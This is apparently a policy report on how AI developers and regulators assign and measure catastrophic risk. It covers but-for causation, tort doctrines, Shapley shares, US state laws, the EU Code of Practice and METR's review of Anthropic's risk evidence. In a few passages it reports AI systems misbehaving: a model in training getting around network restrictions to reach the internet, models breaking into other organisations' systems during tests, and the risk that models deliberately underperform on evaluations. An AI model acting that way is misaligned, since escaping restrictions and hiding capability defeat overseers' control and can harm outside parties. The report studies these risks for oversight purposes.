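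If the leaders of two major developers both want a common rule, neither can easily describe the other's weak safeguards as unavoidable, because each has in effect said it would accept more restraint if the other did too. In the example of attackers who pick the weakest model, a mutual promise or a law could then cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. However, such statements are easy to make, and a company can support a rule in general while opposing any particular version.

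OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are stronger evidence because the company gave up training time and computing power. In August it reported that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account.

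These pauses show that a leading developer can slow down for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could do so for a year. The dangers that prompted them also came from OpenAI's own models. That situation is close to the case of independent accidents, where a company's safeguards reduce total risk whatever others do. A company might behave differently if the danger came from attackers who could switch to a competitor's model.

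Developers would find it easier to agree on a common rule if they knew more about their rivals' safeguards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program OpenAI began in November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If other developers allowed the same and the assessors published comparable findings, a company would no longer have to guess whether its competitors' safeguards were weak. A common rule could also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

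Open-weight models that are already public would remain available under any agreement, so a developer has a reasonable case for counting them as part of the background risk when it estimates what a new safeguard against misuse would achieve. A rival's hosted service is different, because its owner can strengthen the safeguards at any time and a government with authority over the owner can require it to. A regulator could let developers count published weights as background risk but not the weak safeguards of other companies it regulates. For foreign services it doesn't regulate, it could let developers count weak safeguards for a few months at a time and ask for fresh evidence before each renewal.

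## Assigning responsibility when several sources could cause the harm

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because attackers could use a rival's model is making an old legal argument, that the harm would have happened anyway. Courts usually start from the same idea, using the "but-for" test, under which conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it.

The but-for test works badly when several sources could each cause the harm. Suppose two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires reach a house together. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so it would have burned without the other. Under the test, neither camper caused the loss, although a single careless camper would have had to pay for the whole house.

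How often an AI developer could argue that the catastrophe would have happened anyway depends on how the sources of risk are related. If the background risk is 2% a year, the developer's own risk is 0.5% and the two are independent, both sources would cause the catastrophe in only 0.01% of years, so the developer could rarely use this excuse. But if a terrorist group can carry out its attack with either of two open-weight models, both developers can use it every time, even though the attack would fail if neither had published its model.

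### Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold

Meta built the February 2025 version of its safety framework around the but-for test (Meta, 2025). It put a model at the "critical" level, where Meta would stop development, only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of attack scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues note that the scenario had to be one that would not occur without "this particular model".

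Suppose two companies each built a model that could guide the same biological attack. Neither model would be critical under Meta's definition, because neither would be unique. If one company finished earlier, it would have to stop, but its slower rival would not. The next level down, "high", covered models that gave attackers significant help but did not enable any complete scenario. Taken literally, neither definition covered a model that could enable a complete attack if a rival's model could do so equally well.

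Meta has since replaced most of this. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta mainly considers whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. If deploying the model could do so, Meta promises to deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The old phrase remains in the definition of the critical level. A model is critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate that risk, or if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario.

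Meta also changed its baseline. In 2025, it considered only outcomes that nobody could already bring about with existing tools and resources. It now considers outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a catastrophe is no longer excluded because a rival's model could already enable it. Several companies can contribute substantially to the same attack, and under the new wording the same standard applies to all of them. Meta still decides what counts as substantial, and its table of thresholds gives no number.

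### Three developers and one catastrophe

The but-for test also gives strange results when the sources are independent but the risks are large. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. There is a 90% chance that the developer of the first such system has failed to make it safe, in which case it kills everyone. Otherwise, it prevents any later system from doing so.

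The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Total risk is 90% of that, or 89.28%. If one developer withdraws, total risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or 86.4%. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. These three contributions add up to 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points of the risk unassigned to any developer.

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
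|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk if one of the three withdraws | 2.88 points | What would this developer achieve by stopping alone? |
| Risk with only one developer | 72% | How dangerous would this developer be without rivals? |
| Equal share of the total | 29.76 points | How much of the total should this developer answer for? |

A developer deciding whether to stop is right to use the 2.88-point figure if it is sure that its rivals will carry on. But each withdrawal lowers the risk by more than the one before. The first lowers it by 2.88 points, the second by 14.4 and the third by 72. A government that can stop all three developers, or developers that can agree to stop together, can remove the whole 89.28 points, so they should not base their decision on the 2.88 points.

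The 72% figure is useful for deciding whether anyone should start. It is the risk the first developer would add to a world with no such systems, and that step accounts for most of the total risk. Responsibility can't be divided among three developers this way, because three shares of 72% add up to 216%.

The equal share comes from a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It adds the developers one at a time and measures how much each raises the total risk. The first adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. A developer's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order, which here is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3, or 29.76 points. The three values always add up to the total, so all the risk is assigned and none is counted twice. In this example, each developer's Shapley value also equals its own risk, since only the first system matters and each developer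 is equally likely to build it.

Shapley shares are equal only if the developers are alike. If one developer had a 20% chance of building the system and the other two still had 80%, total risk would be 87.12%. The weaker developer's share would be 7.44 points and the others' 39.84 each. These shares work for dividing a risk budget or a bill for damages, but they don't predict what would happen if a developer left. They also require an estimate of total risk for every combination of developers, and ten developers have 1,024 combinations.

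All these calculations assume that developers succeed or fail at building the system independently. But developers use similar technology, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that current methods are powerful enough for all three to build the system, and a 20% chance that none of them can. Total risk is then 72% whether one, two or three developers try. Each developer adds nothing to the risk from the other two, while the Shapley shares are 24 percentage points each. The more similar the developers are, the more easily each can argue that it makes no difference.

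Competition has the opposite effect. If the third developer's presence makes the others hurry, they may take less care. Suppose the chance of failure would be 80% without the third developer, instead of 90%. If it withdrew, total risk would fall by 12.48 percentage points, to 76.8%. A developer that assumes its rivals would behave the same either way would report less than a quarter of that reduction.

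### How courts handle several causes

Judges faced these problems long before AI, mostly in cases about dust, asbestos and drugs. They developed three main ways to relax the but-for test.

**Material contribution** applies when several sources combine to produce one injury. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease after years of breathing silica dust. Some came from pneumatic hammers, and nobody then knew how to control it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to maintain. The worker couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable anyway, because that dust had made more than a negligible contribution. The hammer dust was a background risk, and it did not excuse the employer. By the same reasoning, if attackers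 planned a cyberattack with one company's model and wrote the code with another's, both models contributed.

**Material increase in risk** applies when probably only one source did the damage but nobody can tell which. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that a single fibre could in theory cause. No worker could show which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so under the ordinary test every employer would have escaped liability. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fairchild reasoning published*, the Law Lords relaxed the test in the interests of justice. A worker could recover full damages from any employer whose breach of duty had materially increased the risk.

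The courts and Parliament then disagreed about how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that an employer owed only a share in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the rule, everyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos is now "jointly and severally" liable. The victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that employer has to recover what it can from the others.

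The 2006 Act imposes full liability only for mesothelioma, so English courts can still divide liability proportionately for other diseases, including other asbestos cancers. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after six employers exposed him to asbestos. Biological evidence could not identify which exposure was responsible, but statistics could show how much each had raised the risk. The trial judge divided the damages on that basis, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

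**Market-share liability** applies to identical products. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made it, and decades later she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share of sales unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court required even companies with such proof to pay, treating the payment as a charge for the risk each company had imposed on the public.

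Dividing liability by market share suited the DES cases because every company sold the same drug, so each company's sales were a good measure of the risk it created. AI models differ far more in the risk they create per user. A little-known open-weight model might have 1% of users but attract most attackers because it has no safeguards. If a catastrophe did $10 billion of damage, that model's developer would owe $100 million, and companies with strong safeguards would pay nearly all the rest. Basing each company's share on the risk it created would be fairer, but someone would have to estimate that risk.

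### When each claim is too weak to win

Outside these exceptions, a claimant in a civil case normally must show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. This standard can leave real victims without compensation when background risk is high.

Suppose a town would have 10 cases of a disease each year from background causes, and a company's pollution adds four. Nobody can tell the cases apart, so each of the 14 patients has the same chance of being one of the company's victims:

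probability of causation = added cases ÷ all cases = 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%

All 14 claims fail, and the company pays nothing for harming four people. If it added 11 cases instead, the probability that it caused any given case would be 11 ÷ 21, or about 52%. All 21 claims would then succeed, including those of the 10 people who would have fallen ill anyway. The company becomes liable only when it more than doubles the background number of cases, so a higher background lets it harm more people without paying.

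The 29% may also be too low. The count of added cases shows how many fewer people would have been ill without the company, but its pollution may have made more people ill than that. For example, it could have caused six cases, two of them in people who would otherwise have become ill that year from background causes. The town would still have 14 cases, but the probability of causation would be 43%. We can't tell from the total which of these happened.

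One of the English asbestos cases depended on this standard. Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a factory that made steel drums, and died of mesothelioma. The factory had exposed her to a little asbestos, which raised her risk by 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general atmosphere. The probability that the factory caused her illness was therefore only about 15%, and the trial judge rejected the claim. The law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, reports that the Court of Appeal asked only whether the factory had materially increased the risk, meaning by more than a minimal amount. It did not matter whether anyone was at fault for the other exposure. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the company's appeal, so the company had to pay in full even though it probably had not caused her illness.

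The same arithmetic applies to a single AI catastrophe that investigators can't trace. If the background risk is 2% and the developer's own risk is 0.5%, the developer's system raises the total risk by 0.49 percentage points, to 2.49%. If a catastrophe happens, there is about a 20% chance that it would not have happened without the system, so a claim against the developer fails under the ordinary standard. The claim would succeed only if the developer's own risk were above about 2.04%, or above about 5.3% if the background risk were 5%.

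Evidence about the particular event can help show which source caused the harm. A company that runs a closed model may have records showing that the attackers used it, while attackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines and leave no record with its developer. If courts require a probability above 50% that a developer's model was involved, and do nothing else, a developer that keeps good records is easier to sue than one that keeps none. A regulator could remove this incentive to avoid keeping records by making them compulsory.

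### What California and New York count as a catastrophic risk

The two main American state laws on frontier AI avoid both the but-for test and the 50% standard. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things:

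- given expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". If courts gave the words the meaning they had in the foundry case, any contribution that was more than negligible would be enough, even if a rival's model could have made the same contribution. California's standard jury instructions for ordinary injury cases are less clear. Under them, jurors decide whether conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but an optional sentence excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it. A developer could argue for either reading. The foundry reading fits the words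 of the Act better, because a model can contribute to a disaster without being essential to it.

The question matters less here than in a claim for damages, because the definition mainly determines which risks a company's framework and reports must cover and which harms it must report to the state afterwards. The definition does not by itself make the company pay the victims.

The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act covered "critical harm" that a large developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. The bill was more lenient toward developers when a human attacker came between them and the harm. A version quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* required that the developer's activities be a "substantial factor" in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be a foreseeable and "probable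 consequence" of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's.

A "probable consequence" standard would have been hard to meet for rare disasters. If a model gives terrorists a 0.5% chance a year of causing an epidemic, an epidemic is a foreseeable result of releasing the model but hardly a probable one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter precedent. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm done by third parties if its security was inadequate. The paper suggests that AI companies should also stay responsible when others misuse their systems.

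The final RAISE Act omits the probable-consequence clause. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", as California defines it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's phrase "materially contribute" and, like California's law, does not define it.

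### The exclusion for information available elsewhere

Both laws excuse a developer for one kind of harm that could have happened anyway. They exclude risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The laws define a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

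This exclusion is a limited but-for test whose baseline is today's world without foundation models. If a textbook already explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the explanation creates no catastrophic risk under either law. If the only other source is a rival's chatbot, the exclusion doesn't apply, and both developers have to treat the risk as their own.

| Rule | What takes a risk out of scope | Baseline implied |
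|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | People can already cause the outcome with existing tools and resources | The best tools available today, including rivals' models |
| Meta, second version | People can already cause the outcome without general-purpose AI | Today's world without general-purpose AI |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The information is public in similar form outside foundation models | Today's public information without foundation models |

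AI can still shift the baseline in the state laws. If a chemist used a model to find a new method and then posted the method online, the web page would be a source other than a foundation model. Any developer could then cite the page, and the exclusion would cover a danger that AI helped create. Specialised AI tools may also count as other sources, since they are not general-purpose.

The words "substantially similar form" narrow the exclusion. Someone might need months to find and combine the relevant passages in 40 scientific papers, while a model can turn them into one set of instructions. Those instructions are arguably not public in a similar form, even though each fact in them is public. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed the same problem with a test of what an ordinary person could reasonably find.

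The exclusion also covers only information. If a model carries out a cyberattack or escapes its developer's control, the developer can't rely on the exclusion by showing that other systems could have done the same. This seems right, because each additional system usually increases the danger of accidents and loss of control. The laws also exclude harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute, but that only repeats the main test.

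### Strict liability still requires a cause

Some proposals would go beyond reporting and make developers pay for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on frontier developers, so they would pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Victims would still have to show that a frontier model caused the harm. The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 5224* (2025) would similarly hold developers liable regardless of how careful they had been, but only if the model "factually and proximately caused" the injury.

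The model bill works well when several companies have worked on the same model. Suppose one company trains a model, a second improves it and a third releases it, and the model then causes $10 billion of damage. Victims could collect the full amount from any of the three. If a court set the companies' shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second was bankrupt, the first might have to pay the whole $10 billion and recover only $2 billion from the third. This gives a company a strong reason to be careful about who modifies its models.

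The bill helps victims much less when the possible sources are separate models from rival companies. Joint liability covers only a single "chain of development", so victims who know only that one of five unrelated models helped the attackers still have to show which one. The thresholds cause a similar problem, because the bill covers 100 or more deaths in a year only if they come from a single event or from one developer's models. If each of ten developers had models that caused 90 deaths in separate events in a year, 900 people would die and no developer would reach the threshold.

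For open-weight releases, the bill makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This partly matches the earlier argument that publishers should remain responsible for the risk from weights they release. But if a model is still dangerous after five years, its risk becomes part of the background risk that everyone else has to bear.

### How each rule changes the incentive to take care

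These rules give companies very different reasons to invest in safety. The earlier example of a town with 10 background cases a year and a company that adds four can illustrate this. We assume that each case costs the patient $1 million, the company has broken a legal duty, every patient sues, and nobody is liable for the background cases.

| Rule | Company pays with 4 added cases | With 2 added cases | With none |
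|---|---|---|---|
| Proof above 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full liability for a material increase in risk | $14 million | $12 million | $0 |
| Liability in proportion to risk | $4 million | $2 million | $0 |

If claimants must show a probability above 50% that the company caused their harm, a company that adds 10 or fewer cases pays nothing, so it saves nothing by becoming safer. It would not buy a $1 million filter that prevented two cases, even though the filter would be well worth having. But if it adds 11 cases, preventing just one of them would save it $21 million.

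Full liability gives the company the right incentive to buy the filter, because preventing two cases saves it $2 million. But the company would also spend up to $14 million to remove all four cases, even though that benefits patients by only $4 million. It might abandon a useful product to avoid paying for background cases it did not cause. Courts can justify full liability when every possible source was at fault, as in *Fairchild*, but it is harsh when most of the risk is natural.

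Proportionate liability makes the company pay exactly for the harm it adds, whether it adds four cases or two, but it needs a good estimate of the background. If the company could persuade a court that 12 of the 14 cases came from elsewhere, its bill would fall from $4 million to $2 million. Under the 50% standard, a company that adds more cases than the background also gains by exaggerating the background. Under full liability, a company gains only if it can make its own contribution look negligible.

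Market-share liability weakens the incentive in a different way. Suppose five developers have equal sales and each causes four cases, with damage of $1 million per case. The total damage is $20 million, and each developer pays $4 million. If one spends money to eliminate its four cases, the total falls to $16 million, and it still pays a fifth of that, or $3.2 million. It has prevented $4 million of harm but reduced its liability by only $0.8 million. If each developer paid according to its own risk, that developer's liability would fall by the full $4 million.

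A uniqueness test like Meta's old one gives developers a reason to wait, since they can avoid the strictest duties if a rival releases a comparable model first. The competitor clauses in other frameworks create a similar incentive. A test of material or substantial contribution avoids this problem, because a rival's release doesn't reduce the developer's own contribution. It seems best for regulators to use such a test to decide which risks a developer must manage, and proportionate shares to decide how much it should pay.

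No rule about damages can fully address the largest harms. Kierans and colleagues note that American law caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, and that the cap does not change the risk of harm.

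## Checking whether the target has been met

A regulator needs to know before a catastrophe whether a developer is keeping within its limit, whereas courts award damages afterward. The obvious method is to count incidents and see whether the number has gone up, but this can take decades if background sources cause most incidents.

### How long it takes to see an increase

Suppose background sources cause an average of 10 cyberattacks of a certain kind each year, one developer's model adds an average of one more, and nobody can tell which attacks the model caused. If the attacks occur independently, chance alone will often move the yearly count by about three in either direction. A regulator that wants at most a 5% risk of accusing a harmless developer would have to wait for a year with 16 or more attacks. With the developer's model in use, the chance of such a year is only about 9%.

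Counting for longer helps, because the added attacks grow in proportion to time while the random variation grows only with its square root. After *T* years, the model has added *T* attacks, and the typical random variation (the standard deviation) is √(10*T*). Suppose the regulator also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, which statisticians call 80% power. The added attacks must then be about 2.49 times the random variation, made up of 1.645 for the 5% limit on false accusations and 0.842 for the power. This gives:

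years needed = background rate × 2.49² ÷ (added rate)² = 10 × 2.49² ÷ 1² = about 62

Over 62 years, the regulator would expect 620 attacks without the model and 682 with it, and would act if the count passed about 661. A larger effect would take much less time to detect, because the time needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the added rate.

| Attacks added each year | Increase over background | Years needed |
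|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 62 |
| 2 | 20% | 15.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.6 |

The last two figures are slightly too low because the formula ignores random variation in the added attacks. All four assume that the background rate never changes and that the regulator knows it exactly. If the regulator had to estimate the rate by counting attacks before the model's release, and counted for equally long before and after, it would need about 124 years for each count. If the background rate rose from 10 to 11 for some other reason, the count would look the same as if the model had caused the rise.

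Investigators who can trace each attack to its source can directly count those that came from the developer's models, so they don't need these statistics. Logs and incident reports are therefore much more useful than yearly totals. But tracing may fail for open-weight models.

Catastrophes are too rare for either method to help in advance. With the earlier figures of 2% for background risk and 0.49 points for added risk, the formula gives about 5,200 years, by which time background sources alone would have caused about 100 catastrophes. It would also take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 years to show that it is below 0.1%.

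### What developers and regulators check instead

Since they can't observe the risk directly, developers and regulators rely on four main kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows about own risk | What it leaves unknown about total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Whether the model could give dangerous help if nothing stopped it | How many people would attempt the harm, and what they could do without the model |
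| Tests of safeguards | How often the attacks that testers tried get through | Whether attackers who fail here would succeed with another model |
| Risk models | An estimated probability of harm | Any scenario that the modellers left out, and the true background if their data are poor |
| Written safety arguments | Whether the evidence as a whole supports the developer's claim | Risks from other developers and from hazards unrelated to AI, unless the argument covers them |

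A capability test is most informative when the model fails it. If skilled testers remove the safeguards and still can't get a model to do a dangerous task, attackers probably can't either. A model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous in practice, and many tests are now too easy to show which. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

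A safeguard's failure rate can matter even when it is too small for tests to detect. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts by attackers might succeed 300 times. Tests can also miss a fault in how the company has set up its safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Any estimate of own risk that assumed full coverage during those months would have been too low.

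Only a risk model gives a probability that a regulator can compare with a numerical limit, but its inputs can be very uncertain, as in the ransomware example. It can also leave out some of the ways harm could happen. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

A written safety argument, often called a safety case, is meant to bring this evidence together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual grounds for one: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Outsiders can check a written argument for weak steps. However, all three grounds concern the developer's own system, so total risk can still exceed the public's limit even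 if the argument has no flaws.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has turned much of this into a procedure. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and one way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

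A developer that signs the Code must set criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. For four kinds of risk (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation), it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer must also justify why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

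The Code sets no numerical limit. Developers must estimate probability and severity, but they may do so in words. One of the Code's examples is a probability of "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Nobody can check "unlikely" against a limit such as 0.1% a year, and two developers could use the same word for risks that differ by a factor of 100.

Developers must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understate its ability, or attackers get around the safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of test tasks. If the tests might understate its score by 10 points and new tools might add another 5 after release, the developer should act when the measured score reaches 45%. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who must explain it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces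 these rules.

The limit applies to risks "stemming from the model", which is close to what this report calls own risk, but the definitions still involve background risk. For example, the weapons category includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. The Code doesn't specify a baseline, so the result could depend heavily on which one the developer chooses.

The Code gives some relief to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference, a model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code. The developer must know the reference model's workings well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

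- it creates no materially different route to harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference on general and risk-specific tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. These exemptions are a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but they rely on the reference model being safe, and an older model can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

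The Code separately exempts developers from its requirements on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download. A model that only matches an open one doesn't qualify. The reason seems to be that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one already available for free. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count, so it's unclear whether a model that was worse at most things but better at virology would qualify. The exemption also doesn't cover safeguards against misuse, so a developer can't stop filtering dangerous requests merely because an open model would answer them.

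Some of the Code's requirements make the evidence easier to check. Developers must give testers enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases, and must try to prevent models from deliberately underperforming. They must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The Code also lists adequate sample size and statistical power among the signs of a valid test, a standard developers can meet for a test they can run thousands of times but not for the catastrophe itself.

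### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch).

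The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

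In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report relaying Bloomberg, said formal investigations might open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Investigators can examine such a failure without estimating the background risk, since they know whose models carried out the attacks.

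### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted a different kind of check, the independent audit, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Senate Bill 315 as the first state law in America to require such audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so no company has yet had to undergo an audit under it.

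From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

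The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. These include publishing a framework, following it, and describing how the developer sets thresholds and applies safeguards. The auditor does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework, or fail by missing one of its own promises in a demanding one.

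The Illinois attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. Such a company may well worry more about the publicity from a bad audit than about the Illinois fine.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

An outside assessor can also check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did this for one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in two versions. One assessed the original text, and the other allowed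 for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR broke the argument into its main claims. For each claim, it judged whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It also used material that Anthropic had not published, including the questions from an internal staff survey.

That survey was Anthropic's main evidence, because the models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. Sixteen employees said whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, each might have thought the chance was 40%, which is too high for the risk to count as very low.

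Five employees did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted the missing answer as a no. METR also objected to the survey's wording. The survey told staff that the company would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

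METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, but a model that did all the engineering and experiments could greatly speed up AI development even if people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A developer can therefore be within its limit without having shown that it is. A regulator that looked only at the conclusion would have missed how weak the developer's evidence was, and might have accepted similar evidence for a more dangerous model.

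METR also agreed with Anthropic that risk would be very low across the industry if all developers had similar models and practices. This "absolute" risk is hypothetical, so it doesn't measure total risk when some developers have weaker safeguards.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, so the review was less independent in that respect than an Illinois audit would have to be. METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions, and it wants to remove the general veto in future. Outside reviews of this kind are still not routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for one.

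### Scoring the frameworks

An assessor can check compliance only if the developer has promised something definite. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and quotations for each score. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

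Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the developers had kept within their own limits. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Like Williams and colleagues, they were concerned about measuring risk relative to competitors.

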